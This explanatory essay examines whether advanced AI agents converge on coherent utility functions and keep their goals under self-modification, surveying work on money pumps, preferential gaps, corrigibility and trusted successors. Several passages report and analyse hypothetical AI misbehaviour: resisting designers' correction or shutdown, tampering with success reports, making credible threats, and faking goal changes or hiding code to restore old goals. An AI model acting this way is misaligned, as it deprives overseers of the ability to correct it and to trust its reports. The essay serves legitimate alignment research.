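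Part of the answer may be that people can compare the start of a series of trades with the end. Ruth has soup at both points, but she has $3 more at the start, and none of her preferences favours having less money. If she sees the whole round coming, she has a reason to refuse it. She can do that without repairing the cycle in her preferences, by refusing any swap that would complete a loop. This would protect her money, but she would still have no best dinner when all three were on offer, because she would prefer another to whichever one she chose.

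An agent that can't foresee the full round of trades has even less reason to change its preferences. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, points out that a short-sighted agent with circular preferences gets what it prefers at every step. The pressure to change would have to come from something that takes longer-term results into account, such as a training process that penalises the losses.

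### What the theorems prove

A cycle is only one way to lack a utility function. Writers on AI have often made the broader claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than another it could have followed. They usually cite well-known theorems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems and argues that none of them supports the claim:

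| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Expected utility can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any mention of losses |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but with the agent's probabilities also derived from its preferences | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on its preferences |
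| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero | A reason to have complete preferences, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it is about dominated strategies. But its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences. One critic asked whether this defense would also apply to a rock. Thornley answered that a rock is easy to represent as indifferent between all options, which would give it complete preferences. He had in mind an agent that could be arbitrarily powerful but still had a preferential gap somewhere.

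Omohundro tried to derive expected utility directly from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C, its preferences contain no cycle but still aren't transitive.

Several critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some respect if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a simple example. Suppose that for a move between any two situations, an agent has an amount it would pay or an amount it would have to be paid. If it pays to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A, or it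 would lose money each time it went round.

Thornley accepts that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles. Shah agrees that he built completeness in by giving the agent a price for every move. They therefore disagree mostly about what to call such results and how misleading earlier writers were. Arbital gives a loose version of the broad claim and warns that the standard proofs need caveats. Completeness is a large caveat, because anyone who thinks avoiding losses is enough to produce a utility function has to explain where complete preferences come from.

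Philosophers have tried to fill this gap with a separate money pump for each axiom. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is a book-length attempt, but its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the argument for completeness fails, the others lack a premise they need.

The philosopher Adam Bales discusses a further problem with continuity. Suppose someone prefers a good job to a dull one, and a dull job to being dead, but would take the dull job over any gamble between the good job and death. She also prefers the good job minus a penny to the dull job. She will therefore give up a penny to avoid any chance of death, however small. That may be excessive, but the penny removes the risk, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales concludes that no one has yet given a true exploitability argument for continuity.

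### A money pump for preferential gaps

A preferential gap, unlike indifference, remains when one of the options is slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. As with Ruth's usual dinner, no utility function can represent such preferences.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such gaps, which Gustafsson later discussed. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The owner of A knows in advance that she will face these choices:

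1. She can keep A or swap it for B.
2. If she swapped, she can keep B or swap it for A−.

She has no preference between A and B, so she might make the first swap. She has no preference between B and A− either, so she might make the second. She would then have A− instead of A, and would have lost a dollar for nothing. But the egg's owner could refuse either swap without acting against any preference, whereas Ruth, whose preferences formed a cycle, had a positive reason to make every swap.

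Thornley proposes that she never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she swaps A for B, she has turned down A, so she will refuse A− and keep the album. She may still choose freely between A and B.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. Thornley argues that it won't, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and she prefers B. The rule could force her to take C only if it excluded B for being worse than A. But C is worse than B, so it would also be worse than A. She would have given up A for a choice between two worse options, and if she had foreseen that, she would have kept A.

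The rule needs more care when luck is involved. Suppose someone turns down a guaranteed $50 for a coin toss that pays $200 or $10, and gets the $10. If a trader then offers her $49 for her $10, under the rule she should refuse, which is absurd, because $49 is less than the $50 she turned down. She needs to compare whole plans, including what she would do after each result of the toss, and not just each new offer against everything she has passed up.

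Some philosophers also think that only the options still available should matter, which would rule out any policy based on past refusals. But the question here is whether an advanced AI would lose money, and an AI could easily record what it had turned down.

Another worry is that the rule gradually removes the gaps in preferences it was meant to protect. Once the egg's owner has given up A, she will always choose B over A−, as if she preferred it. One commenter suggests that she is completing her preferences one decision at a time. Thornley accepts that her choices move toward completeness, but they would become complete only after she had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

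### A contract between subagents

In 2019 Wentworth had argued that an agent with preferential gaps need not lose anything. Nate Soares persuaded him that he was wrong, and Wentworth and Lorell set out the new argument with an example about pizza. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The members are called John and David:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
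|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza and sometimes get the chance to swap it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a committee, they have preference gaps between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, and they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

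Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They will then get one offer to swap, either mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, John expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and David expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If both agree beforehand to waive their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni. John then expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and David expects (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so both gain from the agreement.

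The agreement can fail if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the offer of pepperoni always comes when they have anchovy, but the offer of anchovy comes only 40% of the time when they have mushroom. If both always waive their vetoes, David loses out. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract:

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
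| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both waive them | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| John waives his, and David waives his with 40% probability | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The randomised contract keeps the chance of anchovy at 50% and only moves 20% of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain. If anchovy offers were the more common kind, John would waive his veto only some of the time.

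Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Such an agent can gain by randomly filling in its missing preferences. A utility function can represent the choices of an agent without such gaps, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only agents with a utility function have no reason to change further.

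They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and list several problems. One is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Another is that if John and David disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find a contract that both want, although they might be able to place bets with each other. One commenter adds that the argument needs choices that recur and can be reversed, and some choices can't be reversed. For example, John won't trade an outcome in which he lives and David dies for one in which David lives and he dies.

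In a comment on the essay, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell's committee loses because it uses a bad decision rule. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent should avoid any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the rest. If a committee with a mushroom pizza knows that it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom, because pepperoni is better for both members. It will trade for anchovy and may then stop there or go on to pepperoni. The committee needs no contract to do this, and it keeps its gap between anchovy and pepperoni.

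An agent that can't see the later trade will sometimes miss out on pepperoni. But Thornley argues that it won't know it has missed anything, so it will have no reason to change its preferences. A designer who could see that trade might want to change them, but the case for convergence depends on the agent seeing the problem itself.

Even a designer might not gain by completing the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent has a gap between A and B. Half the time, choosing A is a mistake because choosing B would let the agent trade up later to an improved A. The rest of the time, choosing A would let it trade up to an improved B, so choosing B is the mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the first situation came up 60% of the time, always choosing B would cut the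 chance of a mistake to 40%, but the designer would do better still by making the agent look ahead.

Wentworth replies that agents who look ahead may still not know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees leave out this uncertainty. Thornley thinks the Caprice Rule can handle it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent will later be offered pepperoni, and it would accept with probability p. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is then a gamble that gives the agent pepperoni with probability 0.5p and otherwise leaves it with anchovy. The agent can compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. If it has no preference between them, neither choice is a dominated strategy.

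Thornley has the stronger argument about avoidable losses. Wentworth and Lorell's contract does show that an agent with gaps in its preferences should plan its choices together rather than decide whether to veto each trade separately. But an agent that plans this way already gets the gains that the contract offered.

### Does choosing a plan complete the agent's preferences?

Sami Petersen gave a more formal version of the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. The owner of the egg was unexploitable from the start, but only a rule like Thornley's made her opportunistic.

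Petersen's rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may pick any plan that is acceptable by its current preferences and was not previously worse than another. In the egg example, ending up with A− was worse than keeping A from the beginning, so the agent excludes it. The agent may either keep A or swap it for B.

He proves that agents following this rule are opportunistic when they know what each choice will lead to. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agents plan backwards from the last choice to the first. Their preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as there are no cycles in which an agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them. These results are strong evidence against the claim that incomplete preferences inevitably lead to dominated strategies.

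Petersen then asks whether a long series of choices would force such an agent to act as if its preferences were complete, an effect he calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face. If the agent discovers choices it had never considered, trammelling can happen, but only when they bring new options, and only up to a limit. Suppose Ruth ranks legal jobs by pay and musical jobs by pay, but can never compare a legal job with a musical one. As she learns of better jobs, she will rule out worse ones of the same kind, but however many choices she faces, she can still pick either the best legal job or the best musical job.

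This limit depends on the demanding assumption that options fall into separate groups, with every option comparable to all the others in its group and to nothing outside it. The assumption fails if a large enough pay rise would make law better than music. It also fails for Wentworth and Lorell's pizzas, where sausage is better than both mushroom and anchovy, but mushroom and anchovy can't be compared. Many ordinary gaps seem to be like this, since a small improvement to one option doesn't make it comparable to the other, but a large one does.

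In a comment on Petersen's essay, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen had already described in his essay a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, anyone can predict which it will reach, but it still picked that one arbitrarily. In his reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that an agent that chose one of two options it can't compare might choose the other if it faced the choice again, so its first choice doesn't show a preference. He cares instead about which plans the agent was willing to choose beforehand.

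The pizza example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose a single agent adds John's utility to twice David's. Mushroom scores 2 + 2 = 4, anchovy 1 + 6 = 7, and pepperoni 3 + 4 = 7. The agent will always swap mushroom for anchovy, and it is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so it could swap anchovy for pepperoni 40% of the time, exactly as the randomised contract does. More generally, if an agent with several utility functions can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats on all of those functions will maximise some weighted sum of them. An observer who saw an agent follow one such plan for its whole life could therefore describe the agent as having a single utility function.

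To that extent Wentworth is right about how the agent would behave. But its preferences don't fix the weights in advance. Two copies of the agent could face the same choices, pick plans that fit different weights, and both be satisfied. A slight improvement to one plan might not change either copy's choice. Petersen is right that this differs from having had one ranking all along.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AIs that don't resist being shut down. An AI with no preference between earlier and later shutdown might not spend resources to bring about either. Wentworth worries that it would pick a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button, or one in which no one does, and then work to make that happen. Petersen answers that other conditions in Thornley's proposal are supposed to prevent this.

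Self-modification makes preference gaps less likely to last, even if they do the agent no harm. Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps may be indifferent to filling them in, since it would still never make a choice that it now considers worse. It wouldn't need to complete its preferences, but it might not object if a rewrite did so by accident. The gaps could disappear over many rewrites, even without any pressure to remove them, unless the agent had a reason to keep them.

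### Why an advanced AI might tolerate some losses

Even where inconsistency leads to losses, it may not be worth fixing. Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and that this will tend to make it less exploitable. But he thinks making it fully immune to exploitation would probably take more effort than it was worth.

An exploitable preference harms an AI only if someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it, and has the right things to trade. Such a person could often find an easier way to take the AI's money. Swindlers usually rely on false information, threats, or knowing more about the market than their victims, and a perfectly consistent utility function does not protect against any of these.

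Consistency also takes effort that an agent could put into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Calculating expected utility exactly is intractable for an agent that distinguishes too many possible states of the world. The agent could distinguish fewer states or approximate the calculation, but it would lose some accuracy.

Bales also describes a drawback for an agent that builds its own successor. Suppose Ruth designs a successor that ranks soup above burgers and burgers above fish, with no cycle. The successor will sometimes pay to swap fish for soup. Ruth prefers fish to soup, so by her present preferences it is paying for a worse dinner. She might still accept this to avoid trading in circles.

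Successful organisations offer some support for Bales's view. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, and democratic governments change their preferences when a new party wins, yet both survive in competitive environments. He also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent can make finer distinctions between outcomes, so it has more preferences that could conflict, and it may find those conflicts harder to notice.

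Wentworth and Lorell answer part of this by arguing that an agent can lose by making inconsistent choices even if nobody is trying to exploit it, because it keeps facing choices anyway. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, who buys the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, has no opponent, but he still saves fewer lives than he could. Bales's points about exploiters don't defend the administrator's choices. His points about costs still apply, and they suggest that an AI would first fix the inconsistencies that it often meets and that waste a lot. Bales ends with a similar prediction, that advanced AI will come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would have, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk.

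### Does every agent already have a utility function?

Shah is known for a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even Ruth's paying $3 to go round her cycle. If so, knowing that an AI maximises expected utility would not help us predict what it will do.

In comments on Grace's essay about coherence, Shah explains that he was making a narrower point than many readers thought. He agrees that an agent that cares about fairly simple things does best by assigning them consistent values. But he rejects the inference that an intelligent system must care about anything. He doubted, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about things, and he could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't.

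Grace replies by distinguishing agents that weakly have goals, meaning they are sometimes drawn toward some outcomes, from agents that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. She thinks coherence arguments explain why the first kind might turn into the second. Shah agrees that the argument makes sense for that step.

Richard Ngo, commenting on the same essay, thinks Grace still hasn't explained what a preference is inside a real agent. He compares expected utility to a computer game character's health points. People have something like health, and one can prove theorems about health points in a game, but nobody should design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replies that a consistent way of scoring injuries would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepts this. A utility function could similarly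 help predict an AI's choices without being a good guide to how its mind works.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) answers the triviality objection by limiting what the agent can value. Suppose an agent can move to any of three rooms at each step, and its utility depends only on the room it ends up in. Its policy is always to stay where it is. If staying is optimal when the agent starts in the kitchen, the kitchen must be at least as good as the other two rooms. The same is true of each of the other rooms, so the policy is optimal only for a utility function that values all three equally.

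If the agent could also value the rooms it passed through, any policy would fit some utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a nontrivial requirement when an agent is trying to affect something far from its present choice. Their theorem involves no trades or exploiters. It assumes that the agent knows where it is, and they note that the proof fails without this assumption, although it would be easy to add some uncertainty about what each move will do. They also acknowledge that Shah knew his objection was misleading by itself and was using it to make a different point.

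The theorem answers the claim that every policy is trivially coherent, but it doesn't show that staying put is a mistake. An agent with a preferential gap between every pair of rooms might stay put for that reason and be satisfied wherever it started. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* adds that restricting what an agent can value makes a utility maximiser sound more worrying, but someone still has to argue that a superintelligence would be that kind of agent. Coherence theorems can't provide that argument, but developers' efforts to build AIs that achieve distant results may provide one.

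### How far the argument gets

An agent that cares about outcomes and can look ahead has good reason not to act on circular preferences when doing so would lead to a loss. It doesn't need complete preferences to avoid such losses, since both Thornley's rule and Petersen's let it keep some gaps without losing anything. This weakens the step in the convergence argument from reducing waste to having a full utility function. A self-improving AI could stop wasting resources without settling how much one of its goals is worth in terms of another.

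But the same results give little reason to expect the agent's behaviour to look conflicted. To avoid dominated strategies, an agent with gaps in its preferences has to plan its choices together and remember which options it has turned down. While it follows such a plan, it may be indistinguishable from an agent with one fixed goal. The gaps would show mainly in what it might have chosen instead, or in copies of it that chose differently.

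## Would an agent keep its goals if it could rewrite them?

According to the standard argument, an AI that could rewrite its goals would keep them because it would judge any new goal by its present ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a paperclip-making AI that considers switching to thumbtacks and asks which goal would lead to more paperclips.

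### Three ways to score a change of goal

The result depends on which goal the agent uses to make the comparison. Take the chess program described earlier, which can reset its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose it gets a point for each game it wins, expects to win 60% of its games, and gives each game 90% of the weight of the one before. Its future games are then worth

0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6.

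If the agent resets its utility function to give a point for every game, whatever the result, it will score 10, the highest possible total. But it will then have no reason to play well. If it moves at random and loses every game, the change is worth 0 by its original goal.

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would score this choice differently:

| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Version it expects to choose its moves | Keep the goal | Reset the goal |
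|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present version | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its future version | 6 | 0 |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) proves a theorem about each of three kinds of agent: hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent doesn't realise that modifying itself will affect its later choices, so it is indifferent between modifications and might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent will only adopt new versions of itself that choose as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function.

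The proof about realistic agents considers one successor at a time. Suppose the present version makes the best choices by the original goal, and one possible successor would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small chance, so the bad response lowers the successor's expected score. The agent will therefore reject that successor for a version that always responds well. The same reasoning then applies to that version and its successor.

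A realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as adopting faster code that plays the same moves. It may even adopt a version that would act badly in situations that its own actions prevent. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that reports whether it has won.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result. He assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing outside it can read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. A strictly better version would have to make a better choice at some later point, but the present version already makes the best choice at every point, so the agent never changes itself.

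Hibbard's conclusion depends heavily on the condition that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues note that the conclusion holds even for ignorant agents, but only because those agents see nothing to gain from changing themselves. Without the condition, an ignorant agent might install any version of itself, but a realistic agent still wouldn't install a worse one.

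The theorem about realistic agents also makes demanding assumptions: the agent starts out choosing perfectly, knows which of its actions will modify it, can predict what each new version would do, and has no preference for or against self-modification as such. Whether it could verify its predictions about a much more capable successor is a separate problem. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goal. Their work shows which designs would preserve a goal, but not which design a real AI will have. They warn that reinforcement learning can give an agent hedonistic incentives.

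Miller and colleagues interpret such cases differently. If an AI manipulates its own measure of success, they think its designers were wrong about its final goal, which was always to get a high number on that measure. Winning at chess was only a means to that. On this view, the AI has kept its goal, but that wouldn't help anyone who wanted it to play chess.

### When the goal needs correcting

Goal preservation is a problem if the original goal was wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning.

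An agent might also become harder to correct without trying to protect its goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes which improve an agent's expected performance can also erode its ability to learn from later feedback. People could then keep sending corrections that no longer have the intended effect.

Some researchers are trying to define goals that would avoid this resistance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal interruptible if an AI pursuing it accepts correction and if the possibility of an update through a designated channel never changes which actions are best. It also defines a stricter kind of goal, under which any agents the AI has reason to create must accept correction too.

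An agent that didn't mind being changed might change itself, so *Corrigibility Transformation* also gives a test for whether a goal gives an agent reason to do this. The test caps the value of the future after a change of goal at its value with the original goal. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal fails. The hedonistic chess program's goal fails because the cap lowers the score for resetting from 10 to 6, which makes keeping the goal as good as resetting, when before it was worse.

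### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that, in the worst case, even tiny errors in choosing can stop an agent from preserving its goals.

Suppose an agent can get at most one point per step and discounts each step by 10%, so its whole future is worth at most 10 points. It always chooses an option within 0.01 points of the best. It considers a successor that will serve its goal perfectly for 66 steps and then abandon it completely. The loss is worth only

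10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0096

points today, so the agent may accept the successor. But 66 steps later, it will have lost everything it could still have achieved.

More generally, suppose γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before and ε is the largest error the agent makes in choosing. The worst-case loss at step t is then roughly the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ). It grows exponentially until it reaches the second value, which is the most the agent can lose. This takes longer if the agent cares more about the future. With a discount of 1% per step and the same error, it would take more than 900 steps.

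Errors of knowledge don't build up like this. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it protects that slightly wrong goal as carefully as it would the right one, and it loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points, however often it rewrites itself.

Tětek and colleagues' result means that an agent can want to keep its goal, judge every change by that goal, make only tiny errors and still lose it. They don't predict that this will happen to every imperfect agent. They study the worst case, let the agent install any version of itself at any time, and assume nobody outside corrects it. A real agent's mistakes might also partly cancel out.

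### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require this. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). People who predict goal preservation usually allow that an AI could have almost any final goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality.

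Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. There was no cake to eat on Monday while she still had the goal, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem.

They claim that abandoning a goal is not in itself a mistake about means. They don't claim that AIs will abandon their goals, and Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

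One critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. Keeping her goal was a necessary means to painting the wall, so she is irrational at the moment she decides, whatever she wants the next day.

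Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need later. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because you can fail only after you no longer have the goal. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she refuses a necessary means now, not because she fails to paint the wall later.

The disagreement is partly about what a goal is. If Ronya wants cake only on days when she feels like it, she loses nothing if she stops feeling like it. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares tomorrow, her present goal gives her a reason to press the button. The critic has the better argument about goals like Marian's, which are also the kind people worry about in powerful AIs.

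An AI that ignored failures of goals it no longer had would also be of little use. If it only tried to minimise failures of its current goals, it could cut a task's 10% chance of failing to zero by dropping the task, so it would have a reason to drop anything difficult. Developers who want AIs to finish long projects will avoid this design. This is a better reason than rationality alone to expect AIs to keep at least some goals, but it depends on what developers build, so it doesn't apply to every possible AI.

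### How often would an agent prefer to keep its desires?

Even an agent that judges the future by its present desires will sometimes do better by changing them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how likely this is if we know nothing about what the agent wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

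In a simple case, an agent, Sia, first decides whether to keep her desires, and then chooses A or B. If she changes her desires, she will choose B. Suppose she cares only about whether she gets A or B, and is equally likely to prefer either. Then changing her desires is never better than keeping them. If she prefers A, she should keep them, and if she prefers B, it makes no difference because she will choose B either way.

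Gallow also allows Sia to care about the change itself. She then compares B with changed desires to whichever is better with her present desires, A or B. If her scores for these three outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she will keep her desires two thirds of the time. With ten later options instead of two, she would keep them ten times out of eleven.

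This happens because, if she keeps her desires, she will choose later by what she wants now. If she could make her later self follow a plan regardless of its desires, keeping her current ones would no longer have this advantage. She could also change her desires and then take A, so she would be as likely to change them as to keep them.

Gallow gives a counterexample in which an agent can't pursue her goal without losing it. The agent, Sia, wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right button, and pressing the right one makes her want to press the left again.

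He concludes that desire preservation is the most plausible of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, but he doesn't estimate how often an AI would face each kind of decision. He also assumes that an AI's desires are random, which is unrealistic for a trained AI, as he partly acknowledges. Training an AI to do a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. His analysis therefore supports the claim that AIs would tend to preserve their goals, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI would do so in a particular case.

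### Changing a goal to gain trust

An agent with reliable judgement can also have a good reason to change its final goal if other agents will treat it better afterwards. Miller and colleagues extend Omohundro's revenge example to promises, negotiations and blackmail.

Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips, and Alice has enough wire to make 100 of them. The AI promises her a reward for the wire that would leave it with 30 fewer paperclips. Once it has the wire, it will have no reason to give her the reward, so Alice keeps the wire and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking this promise would be as bad as losing 50 paperclips. It would now rather give up 30 paperclips than break the promise, so Alice hands over the wire. The AI ends up with 70 more paperclips than it would have had otherwise, which means its original goal favours the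 change.

The same method can make threats believable. If two agents have to split $100 or get nothing, an AI that has made itself hate getting less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both agents have done this, both will get nothing. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI with enemies could also make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

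Such a change makes sense only if the AI expects it to serve its old goal, cares how other agents will treat it, and can let them see at least part of its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make the change. An AI could also gain more by pretending to change, or by hiding a program that would later restore its old goal. Other agents would expect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

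Every change in these examples passes the test in the standard argument, because the AI judges it by its present goal. But a series of such changes can destroy the original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that form an alliance. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each expects the change to advance its original goal.

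They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose they expect these results:

| Response | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the shared goal | Score by the original paperclip goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Give in | 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

They should give in, judged by their shared goal. The former paperclip AI now hates paperclips, even though it agreed to both changes. It could have avoided this by making sure, when it joined the alliance, that it would reject any later change that was worse according to its original goal.

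Competition could have a similar effect. If many equally advanced AIs were barely surviving, each might have to give more and more weight to being a good ally, until little of its original goal was left. Miller and colleagues think such AIs might end up with almost the same goals, unless they could agree to limit the competition. These are thought experiments, and nobody knows whether advanced AIs will be able to read one another's goals. But they show that an agent's goal may not last, even if the agent judges every change by the goal it has at the time.

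### Agents whose goals already conflict

In all these cases, the agent starts with a single goal or set of desires that it uses to judge a change. An agent with conflicting goals also needs a method for combining them, and what it protects depends on that method.

Suppose Ruth adds up her scores for money, food and her friend's pleasure, counting her friend's pleasure twice. She could edit herself to stop caring about money. She would then choose the fish, which would score 22, over the burgers, which would score 20. But by her present scoring, the fish gets 22 and the burgers get 26, so she rejects the edit and keeps both her goals and the weight she gives to each.

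If she decides by majority, her preferences form a cycle and she has no such balance to protect. Suppose she can turn herself into someone who wants only soup, only burgers or only fish. Two of her three goals favour becoming a soup lover over a burger lover, two favour a burger lover over a fish lover, and two favour a fish lover over a soup lover. Whichever she considers, she would rather become one of the others. But once she makes any of these changes, she will judge any further change by her new goal, so she will stop, and her lasting goal could depend on which change she discovered first.

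The same could be true of the separate drives in shard theory. Richard Ngo, in *ricraz's Shortform*, complains that the theory's supporters neglect how a rational agent emerges from a collection of drives. The formal models of goal preservation also leave this out, since they start with an agent that already has a utility function.

If two drives in one agent settled on a compromise, the result might resemble the alliance between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs. Both drives might do better at first under a shared utility function. But the agent would then use that function to judge later changes, and it could approve one that eliminated one of the drives. The agent could prevent this by giving each original drive a permanent veto over further edits. It would then have no preference between its present goal and any new goal that was better for one drive and worse for the other, so it would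 still have preferential gaps about what to become.

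## Can an agent know that its successor shares its goals?

An agent can want to keep its goal and still be unable to check that its successor will share it. When Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent rejects worse versions of itself, they assumed that it could predict what each new version would do. That can't hold for a much more capable successor. If a chess program could work out exactly which moves a stronger program would play, it could play those moves and be just as strong. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in work that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.)

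The agent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, much as people trust their own future thinking. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, but she wouldn't bother if she expected to spend the minute working out how to lose.

### Proof before every rewrite

A mathematical proof would be an agent's strongest ground for trusting its successor. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so will bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone. If it leaves the code alone, it can keep searching, so it won't accept a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one.

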